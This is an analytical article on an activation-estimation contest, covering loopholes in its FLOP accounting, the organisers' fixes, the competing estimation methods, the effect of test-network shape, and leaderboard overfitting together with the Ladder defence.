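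Entrants also planned around limits that the grader did not enforce. The time limit in the published software was 30 seconds per prediction, but thylinao found a submission that had taken 64.8 seconds on one network without failing. By then, thylinao had dropped several approaches for being too slow.

### Gaps in the counted operations

flopscope's own prices had gaps as well. At the start of Phase 1, it charged the same for an operation whether the numbers were 32 bits long, 64 bits long or complex. A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, and multiplying it by an ordinary number multiplies both members of the pair. As jamespayor pointed out in the thread under AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!*, a sampler could therefore put two values through the network for the price of one.

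Entrants could similarly pack multiple values into one 64-bit number and multiply them all by the same factor in one operation. In decimal terms, 12,000,034 holds both 12 and 34. Multiplying it by 5 gives 60,000,170, which holds both products, 60 and 170. AIcrowd says many submissions used the 64-bit method.

The other large gap arose because AIcrowd had decided to count computing with values but not moving them around, so copying, joining and looking up data added nothing to the measured compute. An entrant could compute a large table of results in advance and then look up answers in it instead of calculating them. Many submissions did this too.

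While these gaps were open, nobody could tell from the leaderboard which methods were good. One participant volunteered that two of their recent entries were "just flops accounting tricks" and that their true score should be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Another, RomanChernenko, complained that it was impossible to separate real scores from number packing. An entrant who sees a rival far ahead and can't tell why may abandon a good method or start looking for a trick.

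AIcrowd changed the prices on 24 July and regraded the affected submissions:

| Operation | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply two 64-bit numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Multiply two complex numbers | 1 | 6, or 12 in 64-bit form |
| Copy or join data, per number written | 0 | 1 |
| Look up or sort data, per number written | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying two complex numbers takes six ordinary operations, four multiplications and two additions. The new operation weights removed the advantage of packing, but they also raised the compute counted for entrants who had never tried it. NumPy uses 64-bit numbers by default, so AIcrowd warned that entrants who had not thought about number formats would see their compute roughly double. skibidi toilet found that a calculation could switch to 64 bits unnoticed, and that switching it back improved the score by a factor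 of exactly 2.00, more than most statistical ideas in the contest did.

One kind of packing still lowers the compute count. A 32-bit integer can hold 32 yes-or-no values, and a single logical operation processes all of them. thylinao measured a 32-fold reduction in counted compute. AIcrowd reproduced the result but left the counting rule unchanged, because flopscope cannot distinguish 32 packed values from one ordinary integer, and a higher count would penalize every entrant who used integers normally. The trick helps little in this contest because nearly all the work is on fractional numbers.

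flopscope overcounted some operations. It counted multiplications by zero in full, although ReLU sets about half of a layer's outputs to zero, and jamespayor estimated that skipping the zeros would halve the compute for running samples. At the AIcrowd town hall in July, the Alignment Research Center said it might count these multiplications at a lower rate, but entrants who wanted the saving had to arrange their data to avoid the zeros themselves. flopscope also counted 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, so entrants had no reason to try saving compute with less precise arithmetic.

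### Hacking the meter and reporting its faults

At the launch, the Alignment Research Center warned that flopscope was "definitely hackable", for example by altering the counts it keeps in memory, and made entrants responsible for making sure their submissions didn't do this. The warning covered code written by language models. An entrant who tells a model to lower the score and doesn't read the code could submit a hack without knowing it.

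Tampering with the count is plainly cheating, but using an operation that the organisers' meter undercounts is harder to classify. AIcrowd decided that finding such a gap would not by itself disqualify anyone. The organisers would correct the count for that operation and rerun all affected submissions. They also thanked several finders by name, including williawa, who found that flopscope undercounted the work of solving batches of equations, and jtel, who reported and fixed a fault that gave some empty operations a negative count. Reports could earn community prizes of $500 to $5,000.

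This was a sensible policy for a meter with many faults. If organisers disqualify people for finding a gap, they will hear about fewer gaps, and people who find one will have more reason to use it quietly. Regrading also removes most of the advantage of keeping quiet, if the organisers eventually discover the gap.

The policy was less clear about residual time. Under the August update, entrants could still bundle compiled code, but the conversion rate might change if final entries were "deliberately built around this arbitrage". thylinao asked whether there would be a minimum share of counted operations. AIcrowd said no in *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*, because a low share could have innocent causes. Entrants were not allowed to use residual time as a "second compute lane" that does more than 10¹¹ FLOPs a second, and the Alignment Research Center would decide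 doubtful cases by reading the code. It could adjust or re-evaluate an entry, or disqualify it for deliberate circumvention.

Entrants were allowed to do arithmetic outside flopscope, but only up to a certain speed. Competently written code using an ordinary matrix library on one core would exceed that limit.

### From 16 processors to a ban

In August, AIcrowd restricted participants' code to one physical core and gave the other seven to flopscope. According to thylinao, top leaderboard scores changed by a factor of about 6, roughly what one would expect if the leaders had gone from using eight cores to one. Some entries still got nearly all their compute from residual time. They had 2 to 13 million counted FLOPs per network but a charge of 230 to 270 billion.

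The remaining discount of 1.5 to 2 was too small for plain sampling to beat the better samplers, but a good sampler could still improve its score by moving computation outside the meter. jamesrahenry summarises a participant's audit of the new compute values assigned to operations, which found no gaps among the counted operations but did not settle the question of residual time.

Residual time does not explain everything odd on that leaderboard either. jamesrahenry notes that the final public rescore of Phase 1 removed, without a technical explanation, two entries with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. These scores were about 960 and 60 times better than Team Puffi's. A 16-fold discount on compute would improve the same sampler's score by far less.

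*Recommendation* proposed three ways to deal with residual time. The smallest change was a cap of perhaps tens of milliseconds, enough for Python to issue its instructions. The organisers would have to choose the cap carefully, and a little hidden arithmetic could still fit under it. The post's first formula charges for residual time only up to the cap, so any time beyond that would not be charged, which is worse than the original problem. The post's alternative, which rejects entries whose residual charge exceeds 5% to 10% of their counted FLOPs, would work better.

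The organisers could also raise the number of FLOPs charged per second to match the hardware. thylinao favoured this, arguing that people can work around a limit on cores but not around the rate. However, a processor does some operations about a hundred times faster than others, so no single rate suits them all, and scores would still vary with the machine. AIcrowd objected that a higher rate would mostly hurt honest entrants, and skibidi toilet's measurements support this. At 10¹² FLOPs a second, the 0.114 seconds that this entry spent issuing instructions would have used 42% of the budget, about as much as the entire entry was using.

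The third proposal was to score only counted operations and forbid all other computation. Identical files would then get identical scores, and fast code would bring no benefit. But entrants could no longer use their own libraries, and someone would have to enforce the ban.

In Phase 2, AIcrowd set the conversion rate to zero, so that only counted FLOPs entered the score, and limited residual time to 0.4 seconds per network. If an entry exceeded that limit, its prediction for that network was replaced with all zeros. Submissions could contain only Python source and data files. The rules prohibited bundled numerical libraries, compiled code, parallel threads and any computation during a flopscope operation. AIcrowd enforced these rules through automated checks and human review.

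The ban on compiled code probably limits uncounted compute more than the 0.4-second cap does. In 0.4 seconds, a core running a fast matrix library could do about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. That is under 4% of the Phase 2 budget, but the leading entries were using only about 15% of the budget, so it would have given them roughly a quarter more compute, all uncounted. Ordinary Python is thousands of times slower at arithmetic, so it can add very little in the same time.

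Entrants could still do as much computation as they liked before submitting. Data files could hold trained weights and precomputed tables, and AIcrowd acknowledged at the town hall that it had no way to track offline compute. The organisers said only that a learned estimator was less likely to win the judged prize than a more theoretical one.

The cap could also fail a submission because of how its code was written, as konstantin_baltsat reported in *Shipped covariance_propagation example trips the Phase 2 residual cap locally*. One submission failed on 5 of 50 networks, and its average score went from about 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.081, nearly a million times worse. In 166 places, the program needed an actual number from flopscope in Python and had to wait for all pending work to finish, which counted as residual time. Most of these places were in a precautionary safety check. After the author removed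 these steps, the same mathematics with the same number of FLOPs passed on all 50 networks.

So running time still mattered, but now as a pass-or-fail limit. konstantin_baltsat saw total times of 41 to 52 seconds for identical FLOPs, and suspected that an entry close to the time cap might pass one day and fail another.

### Doing the same arithmetic with fewer operations

With outside computation banned, entrants could still lower their metered compute by reorganising the work inside flopscope. The most important technique was Strassen multiplication. Multiplying two matrices in blocks usually means cutting each into four and doing eight smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus some extra additions. For large blocks this reduces the total FLOPs, because multiplying two n × n blocks takes about 2n³ FLOPs and adding them takes only n². Applying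 the method again to each smaller multiplication, for five rounds in all, requires 7⁵, or 16,807, small products instead of 8⁵, or 32,768.

The faster matrix multiplication that brought skye_nygaard's Phase 1 entry within its budget improved the score by a factor of 1.54 in a test on 100 networks, with the error unchanged and everything else held fixed. In Phase 1, residual time had limited how far entrants could take this method. *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score* found that deeper recursion raised the charged compute in every test without changing the predictions.

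In Phase 2, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, described a cumulant-propagation entry that used Strassen multiplication, and asked the sponsor whether the accounting rules allowed it. The answer came on 11 September 2026: entrants could use the technique through flopscope operations, to any depth. 504aldo's successive versions show how much it contributed:

| Main change | Share of budget | MSE | Score |
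|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.509 | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Skip work the last layer does not need | 0.478 | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.95 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Compress contributions from earlier layers | 0.367 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.90 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One level of Strassen | 0.346 | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.37 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Five levels of Strassen | 0.268 | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.70 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Use it for the remaining products | 0.253 | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

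The score halved while the error got about 2% worse. Changes to the estimator cut compute by 28%, and Strassen multiplication cut the remaining compute by 31%.

The sponsor should be pleased with only some of those savings. Reducing the compute a calculation needs is progress towards beating sampling, and sometimes it decides whether a method can compete at all. 504aldo reports that the third-order algorithm in Wu and colleagues' paper would need 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget at this network size. An early version of the entry combined terms so that each earlier layer's contribution took four large matrix multiplications instead of about seven, with the same result up to rounding.

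Each ReLU layer makes the distribution less like a bell curve, and later layers carry that effect forward. Through the compression step, 504aldo also found that the matrices describing this effect become concentrated in fewer directions as it passes through more layers. After one layer, 128 of the 1,024 directions hold about half of the total, and after five they hold at least 92%. At the AIcrowd town hall, the organisers had named a similar idea, spending more compute on the directions that vary most, as the most promising way to make cumulant propagation work in deep networks. The compute penalty therefore pushed an entrant towards the kind of structure that interested the organisers.

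Strassen multiplication speeds up sampling as readily as calculation. The Alignment Research Center had designed the FLOP count to let entrants "focus on higher-level algorithm design" instead of optimised code, and it says in its guidelines for the judged prize that it is "less interested" in careful performance optimisation. The score prize rewarded such optimisation anyway. One entrant who had adapted 504aldo's published code changed a single constant, the smallest block size, from 32 to 8. The error did not change, but the score improved by 3.5% and the entry rose 14 places, to around 80th. Blocks of 4 used slightly more compute than blocks of 8, because the extra additions outweighed the saving.

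Some of these savings may exist only in the FLOP count. Real processors are efficient on large blocks but not on tiny ones, which is partly why deep recursion failed in Phase 1, when the score included time. Removing time let the organisers stop entrants from exploiting fast hardware, but it also removed the penalty for methods that run slowly on it.

The organisers could have removed the advantage of Strassen multiplication by building it into flopscope and using the lower FLOP count for everyone. Entrants would then have had to save compute by exploiting the structure of the networks. The September ruling partly removed the advantage, since it made clear that the technique was allowed, and 504aldo had already released working code that anyone could copy.

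## How the choice of test networks decided which methods won

Relatives of sampling led in Phase 1. For Phase 2, the organisers replaced networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep with networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and a cumulant-propagation entry that ranked about tenth beat plain sampling by a factor of roughly 200. The scoring formula alone cannot explain this change, because it was the same in both phases, and neither can Strassen multiplication, which helps sampling and calculation alike.

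A search found no final standings for either phase, so the comparison uses the public leaderboards. The prizes depend on the private re-evaluation, and AIcrowd was due to name the winners on 15 November 2026.

### Why depth hurts calculation and width helps it

Every ReLU introduces a small error into cumulant propagation's statistical summary of a layer, and that error carries into the next layer. The size of the weights determines how the error changes after that. The organisers chose a size at which signals neither fade nor explode, which jamesrahenry calls "the edge of chaos" in *predicting a network without running*.

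An error in the means stays roughly the same size as it passes through the network, because multiplying by the weights roughly doubles its squared size and ReLU roughly halves it again by switching off about half the neurons. An error made in layer 3 therefore reaches layer 32 at close to full size, along with the errors from all the layers in between. In the census of Phase 1 methods, jamesrahenry credits the participant hyojun_kwon with showing that errors in the mean keep their size and add up across layers.

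Another participant, amalgonim, tested which part of the summary caused the error by replacing some of the calculated values with true ones. The mean squared error was 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ with true means and calculated variances, but about 50 times larger, 7.07 × 10⁻⁵, with calculated means and true variances.

Correcting the summary partway through is hard because errors from different layers partly cancel. When trim_qewas replaced the calculated variances with the true ones at every layer, the final answer got 8.5 times worse. A correction at the end worked better. pscamillo reported in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* that covariance propagation overestimates the last layer's averages by nearly the same proportion on every network. Multiplying the estimates by about 0.992 cut the error roughly threefold with almost no extra compute.

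Tracking higher-order cumulants makes each step more accurate on shallow networks, but it helps much less on deep ones. hyojun_kwon ran the organisers' own third-order method at several depths. It reduced the error 46-fold at 4 layers, apparently relative to covariance propagation, but only 1.3-fold at 32 layers, where it had become unstable. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied the third-order error by 3.1, 7.9 and then 11.8. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with 61.5 GB, and at 32 layers on one with 122 GB.

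The 1.3 may be too low. pscamillo's rescaled covariance estimate roughly matched the third-order method at 32 layers, which would put the gain near 3, and Team Puffi's measurements imply a gain between 5 and 6. All of these are far below 46. Team Puffi also fitted how the error grows with depth, and the fit implies that doubling the depth multiplies the third-order error by about 6.5 and the fourth-order error by about 17. The error of plain covariance propagation grew less, from 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the 8-layer warm-up networks to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the 32-layer ones.

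Width helps because each neuron adds up weighted outputs from the whole previous layer. A sum of many small, weakly related terms is close to normally distributed even when the terms are not. In the toy network, A − 2B was badly lopsided because it had only two terms. A sum of 1,024 terms is much closer to the normal distribution that the ReLU formula assumes.

To separate the two effects, jamesrahenry compared a simple calculation with plain sampling at equal FLOPs, on networks of seven depths and five widths. With 12 layers, calculation won at every width. The depth at which sampling matched calculation increased with width, from under 24 layers at width 64 to about 32 at width 256 and at least 48 at width 1,024. Phase 1's networks were right on this boundary, where the median ratio between the two methods' errors was 1.04 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.38). Phase 2's networks, with 16 layers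 at width 1,024, were well inside the region where calculation wins.

### What led in Phase 1

jamesrahenry's census sorts the published Phase 1 entries by technique. It covers only people who chose to publish: amalgonim looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than amalgonim's own, nearly all of them undocumented.

Entries that relied on calculation without sampling did worst. In a *Phase 1 write-up* of a cumulant method, jamesrahenry reported a score of 9.97 × 10⁻⁷, worse than plain sampling's, even after fitting constants to keep the chain of calculations stable. trim_qewas scored much better, at 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, by blending a calculation from means and covariances with a small number of sampled inputs. trim_qewas's companion volume, *Everything we measured on the White-Box ARC Estimation Challenge*, lists 54 classes of method as closed.

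Among the improved samplers, qi_zhang5's quasi-Monte Carlo entry scored 1.46 × 10⁻⁷.

Fixed grids removed almost all randomness from the choice of inputs. The networks add no constants to their weighted sums, so doubling an input doubles every output. An entrant can therefore average over the input's length exactly, as skibidi toilet did, and use compute only on its direction. Several teams arrived at the same 66,048 directions as skye_nygaard. These come from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used both forwards and backwards. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle. konstantin_baltsat's version scored 1.44 × 10⁻⁷. Entrants who use a grid still estimate the average from a limited number of runs, which is presumably why AIcrowd described the leading methods as variations of sampling.

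Hybrids used a quick calculation or a small trial run to find neurons that hardly ever activate, and skipped them. Neurons that are nearly always active are also easy to handle because they behave like plain sums, so the hybrids could use most of their compute on the uncertain ones. Team SOX published an early version that scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, and pranay212 combined it with a grid and reached 1.23 × 10⁻⁷.

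| Published Phase 1 entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi | Grid, skipping and a calculated correction | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| kaileh57 | Grid and skipping | 9.69 × 10⁻⁸ |
| pranay212 | Grid and skipping | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ |
| konstantin_baltsat | Grid | 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ |
| qi_zhang5 | Improved sampling | 1.46 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Grader's own sampler | Plain sampling | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| jamesrahenry | Calculation only | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ |

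Grids with skipping therefore led the published field, though the best of them also used calculation. Team Puffi calculated the averages at layer 9, where the method was still accurate, compared them with the grid's results there, and used the difference to adjust the final answer. This cut the error by 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%). Another entrant, mliston, tried the same kind of correction at different layers. Correcting at a later layer always worked better when the averages were almost exact, but worse when they were calculated, as would be expected if errors accumulated.

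ednacob finished first on the final public leaderboard with a score of 1.85 × 10⁻⁸, after AIcrowd had removed two entries with better scores. ednacob's method is unpublished, but its raw error was about a fifth of what the standard grid achieves. kaileh57 proved that, for idealised, infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed grid of the same size can beat the standard one by more than a tiny fraction of a percent unless it gives some directions negative weights. jamesrahenry guesses that ednacob found a way to weight the directions differently for each network. Andrei Bulzan had shown that such weights could cut the error about 5.5-fold if chosen using the correct answers, but had found no way to choose them without those answers.

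Calculation could still work on deep networks in principle. When trim_qe gave a calculation the true means and covariances at every layer, it scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than any published entry. When the calculation also had each neuron's true skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), it scored 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, which would have beaten ednacob. But entrants have no access to those true values, and nobody found a way to calculate them accurately enough through 32 layers.

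### Two entries that avoided sampling anyway

Team Puffi submitted a second, purely mechanistic method alongside its grid. The mechanistic method scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse than the grid. In the forum post *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team admitted that this method did not do well but said they had wanted to try something "from a more mechanistic side". They also entered the grid in case it finished near the top.

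The mechanistic entry clearly improved on the organisers' starting point. It tracked cumulants up to third order and rebuilt a compressed version of the fourth order at each layer, using algebra borrowed from cosmology. On 30 test networks, its error was 77% lower than the third-order method's and 48% lower than the fourth-order method's, and it used about a two-hundredth of the fourth-order method's compute. But its error was still about eight times the standard grid's.

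The other entry was a learned estimator by Keenan Pepper (keenanpepper). The challenge was to predict a network's average activations more accurately than by running it many times. Pepper (2026) took that wording literally in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*: "Quasi-Monte Carlo is running it many times, so we built the other thing". The estimator carries means, second moments and part of the third-order statistics through all 32 layers. It scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶, three times worse than plain sampling.

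Both entries were also eligible for the judged prize, for which the Alignment Research Center preferred mechanistic methods, so entrants could still benefit from submitting them despite a low rank. The Phase 1 formula alone gave entrants no reason to publish either method.

### What happened when the networks changed

In the Phase 2 announcement, AIcrowd said the networks were now "wider and shallower", a change meant "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". The organisers still expected handling depth to be a challenge at 16 layers.

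The most detailed public evidence of what followed comes from 504aldo, a one-person team that ranked around tenth on 10 September. Its cumulant-propagation entry used a quarter of the compute budget and had a raw error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸, 56 times lower than the error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling with the full budget. Multiplying the two factors gives an advantage of about 220-fold.

Plain sampling is a weak baseline, since the best published Phase 1 method beat it by a factor of 7. 504aldo's entry would still have led by a factor of about 30 if that entire improvement had carried over to the new networks, and by a factor of about 6 if someone had reproduced ednacob's 35-fold advantage.

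Most of the accuracy came from adding third-order cumulants. Covariance propagation had an error of 3.93 × 10⁻⁶, and the first third-order version reduced it 88-fold, to 4.46 × 10⁻⁸. The same step had helped very little in Phase 1. 504aldo then roughly halved the error by approximating the fourth order. Computing it in full would have used nearly the whole budget, but 504aldo noticed that the part that mattered was close to a fixed multiple of the covariances at each layer, so one number per layer could replace most of the calculation.

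On 10 September marius_binner led with a raw error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and 15.8% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, half of 504aldo's. Team Puffi was also among the leaders. None of the leaders had explained their Phase 2 methods by then. 504aldo could not find a way to run the published approach with so little compute, and suspected that the leaders represented the cumulants differently. They most likely used some form of cumulant propagation, because plain sampling with the same compute would have had an error more than 400 times larger than marius_binner's. But this is an inference from accuracy and compute use, and a new kind of hybrid could match both.

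### How much the shape of the networks explains

Several other things changed at the same time as the shape. The budget grew eightfold, AIcrowd banned outside computation, the daily limit on submissions fell from 50 to 10, and the prizes doubled. Entrants had also spent the summer reading one another's work. The best way to isolate the effect of the shape is to follow methods that stayed the same:

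| | Phase 1 (256 × 32) | Phase 2 (1,024 × 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Error of plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Error of covariance propagation | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Error of third-order propagation | About 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Budgets needed by the published third-order algorithm | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The covariance estimator shows the effect of the test networks most clearly, because AIcrowd supplied it as an example in both phases and nobody tuned it for either. Its score went from ten times worse than plain sampling to three times better, a swing of about 31-fold, under the same scoring formula. Roughly a factor of 8 came from calculation becoming more accurate relative to sampling at equal compute. The remaining factor of 4 came from the formula's floor, which counted the method as using 10% of the budget even when it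 used less. Its actual use rose from 0.6% to 2.35% on the wider networks, so the floor hurt its score less.

The size of the improvement also fits the (L/n)ᴷ limit on relative error that Wu and colleagues conjectured. The ratio of depth to width fell by a factor of 8, so the limit for K = 3 falls by a factor of 8³, or 512. The third-order errors in the table, divided by the output variance, fell by a factor of about 520. This match is closer than we should expect, since the two errors come from different programs and different test networks. For covariance propagation, the limit falls by a factor of 64, and the relative error fell by a factor of about 32.

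Sampling did slightly worse on the shallower networks in Phase 2. As a random ReLU network gets deeper, its outputs depend less on the input, so fewer samples are needed to estimate the average accurately. The variance of a single sample was about 0.04 in Phase 1, and plain sampling's Phase 2 score implies a variance of about 0.08.

The new width was probably worse for the grids. In n dimensions, a complete set of the directions entrants used has n(n + 2) members. At width 256 that is 66,048, almost exactly the number of inputs the Phase 1 budget allowed. At width 1,024 it is 1,050,624, about 16 times the number the Phase 2 budget allowed. Entrants could use part of the set, but skye_nygaard's Phase 1 tests suggest that the loss in accuracy outweighs the savings in compute.

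The larger budget cannot explain the change of leaders, because the budget was enough for about 65,000 plain samples in both phases. The third-order algorithm even needed twice as large a share of the budget as before. Its arithmetic grows as n³L² and the budget grew roughly as n²L, so that share grows as n × L.

The code restrictions removed the advantage, up to 16-fold, that samplers could get by running outside flopscope. Even if a Phase 2 sampler had kept all of that advantage and the sevenfold improvement of the best published Phase 1 entry, it would have improved on plain sampling by a factor of 112, about half of 504aldo's 220.

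The new shape explains only part of that factor of 220. The covariance example, which needed no work from entrants, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 3. 504aldo's first third-order version improved on that example by another factor of 18. The new shape made this step worthwhile, but 504aldo still had to reorganise the published algorithm to fit the budget. Later work added the last factor of 4, about half through better accuracy and half through lower compute, including the savings from Strassen multiplication.

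The number of cumulant entries on the Phase 2 leaderboard is not good evidence of how many people would have chosen the method independently. 504aldo released working code in September, and another participant counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts. Language models may also have pushed entrants towards similar ideas, as Bulzan suspected had happened in Phase 1.

### Choosing a test to suit a method

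Changing the networks to favour cumulant propagation looks like rigging the contest. Whether it was depends on what the organisers wanted to learn.

Phase 2 added little evidence about whether calculation beats sampling. Wu and colleagues had already beaten sampling comfortably on networks 256 wide with 4 hidden layers, which have the same ratio of depth to width as the Phase 2 networks. The AIcrowd challenge page had also said from the start that the organisers' methods break down as depth grows. The organisers could therefore be fairly sure in advance whether calculation would beat sampling on the new networks.

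The Alignment Research Center's main conjecture is much broader. It covers any computation that starts from random inputs, so success on an easy case hardly tests it. Phase 1 was the harder test, and the published mechanistic methods failed it. That doesn't refute the conjecture, because a suitable estimator may exist even if nobody found it in six weeks. Besides the counterexample to their stronger conjecture, Hilton and colleagues report estimators that strictly beat sampling in several settings, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula.

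If the organisers wanted better mechanistic methods, the change was sensible. Phase 1 had rewarded arranging input directions, which interested the sponsor less than what Phase 2 rewarded, which was making a third-order calculation more accurate with less compute. 504aldo cut the published algorithm's compute from 3.7 times the budget to about a quarter of it, with half the error of the first working version. Few entrants would have had a reason to try this without the new network shape.

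The organisers were also open about the change. The Alignment Research Center had warned in June that the width and depth of the test networks would probably change in later rounds, and AIcrowd explained why when Phase 2 opened. Entrants who had spent Phase 1 perfecting a grid could fairly complain that their work was lost, but they had not been misled.

There is also some independent reason to test on wide networks. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128. Phase 2's ratio of 1/64 is much closer to that than Phase 1's 1/8. The comparison is loose, because language models have connections that let signals skip layers, and training changes how errors travel through a network. Still, Phase 1's 256 × 32 networks were no more natural a test than Phase 2's.

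A more serious weakness is that each phase used networks of a single shape. 504aldo's entry contains a table of 16 constants, one for each layer, fitted on eight public networks of the Phase 2 shape. On any other shape, it switches to a simpler method. Its score is weak evidence of how well the method would do at 24 layers or at half the width.

The organisers could instead have tested every entry on networks of several shapes. They could divide each score by plain sampling's score on the same network and average the logarithms of the ratios, so that halving the error would count equally on every shape. If they averaged the raw errors, the networks with the largest errors would dominate the ranking. The best entry would then probably contain both a sampler and a calculation and choose between them based on the network's width and depth. To build it, entrants would have to find out where each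 method stops working.

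## What public leaderboards reveal, and how entrants fit to them

An entrant can fit a method to the individual networks in a test as well as to their shape. In Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the public leaderboard ranked teams on 50 networks, and each team could submit 50 entries a day. An entrant learns a little about the test networks from every score, and over many submissions this can be enough to raise a score without improving the method.

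### How scores leak the answers

Suppose a contest asks entrants to label four pictures as cats or dogs. The correct labels are cat, dog, cat, cat, and the leaderboard shows the share of labels an entry gets right. An entrant who answers "cat" four times scores 75%. Changing only the first answer to "dog" lowers the score to 50%, so the first picture must be a cat. The second picture must be a dog, because changing only that answer raises the score from 75% to 100%. An entrant can work out n labels this way with at most n + 1 submissions, without looking at the pictures.

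Some scoring formulas reveal the correct labels faster than others. Under log loss, an entry gives a probability for each possible label, and the penalty depends on the probability it gave the correct one. An entrant who gives each case a different probability can sometimes work out several labels from a single total score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack based on log loss that got a perfect score in a cervical cancer screening contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The attack ranked fourth of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, which Kaggle used mostly to give entrants feedback.

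*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes Moritz Hardt's majority-vote attack, which needs no decoding. An entrant submits many lists of random answers to a yes-or-no test and keeps the lists that score above 50%. The entrant then submits, for each case, the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard and another 8,000 for the final scoring. On 4,000 labels, a random list gets 2,000 right on average, give or take about 32. The lists that score above half get about 2,025 right on average, or 50.6%, so each is slightly more likely than not to be right about any given public label. A majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k random lists and n public labels, it gets a share of about Φ(√(k/(πn))) of the public labels right, where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. For 4,000 public labels, that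 works out as follows:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list, public score | Majority vote, public score | Majority vote, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The kept lists contain no information about the other 8,000 labels, so the vote is no more accurate on them than random guessing. The entrant doesn't need to know which labels are public.

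Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here. Coarser rounding would also hide most of the real differences between good entries. Limiting submissions helps more. Submitting 1,000 lists would take almost ten years at two a week, but 20 days at 50 a day.

Few people would submit random answers on purpose, but an honest entrant does something similar by trying many small changes, keeping those that raise the public score and combining the resulting models.

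### A leaderboard that reports less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less information about their scores. It compares each new submission's score with the entrant's best reported score. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant cannot tell whether the new submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

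This limits the leak because scores lie between 0 and 1. With a margin of 0.01, a team can improve its reported score at most about 100 times, however many entries it submits, and every other reply repeats the previous score. Far fewer sequences of feedback are therefore possible, so an entrant could arrive at far fewer entries by following them. Blum and Hardt show that, with high probability, the public test set is accurate for all of those entries at once.

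Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the Ladder's best reported score differs from the best true score by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack creates an error proportional to √(k/n). If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000 with 4,000 test cases, this error grows tenfold, while the Ladder's limit grows by about 11%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log(k)/n).

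The Ladder's guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. With 4,000 cases, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, the theorem allows an error of about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulation. Even when they adapted the attack to it, its error stayed within what one would expect from picking the luckiest of the random lists, about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

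An organiser who sets the margin in advance may choose badly, so Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It bases the margin on the cases that only one of the two entries, the new one or the previous best, gets right. Suppose there are 200 such cases out of 4,000. By luck alone, the new entry would typically gain or lose about √200, or 14, correct answers. If it corrects 108 mistakes and makes 92 new ones, its net gain is 16 and the Ladder reports the improvement. If it corrects 104 and makes 96, its net gain is 8 and the Ladder repeats the old score.

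In a test on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, this version changed only a few of the top ten places, and the teams involved were too close to separate statistically. The drawback is that entrants don't hear about small real improvements, which matters in a contest that people win by accumulating many of them.

The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that, for the same accuracy, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

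### How much overfitting happens in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) tested for this effect in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which feeds the leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winners. If entrants had fitted their entries to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

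The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. They compared public and private scores for all submissions, then for the top 10% on the public leaderboard, where fitting to that leaderboard should be worst. They also calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce gaps between public and private scores as large as the ones they saw.

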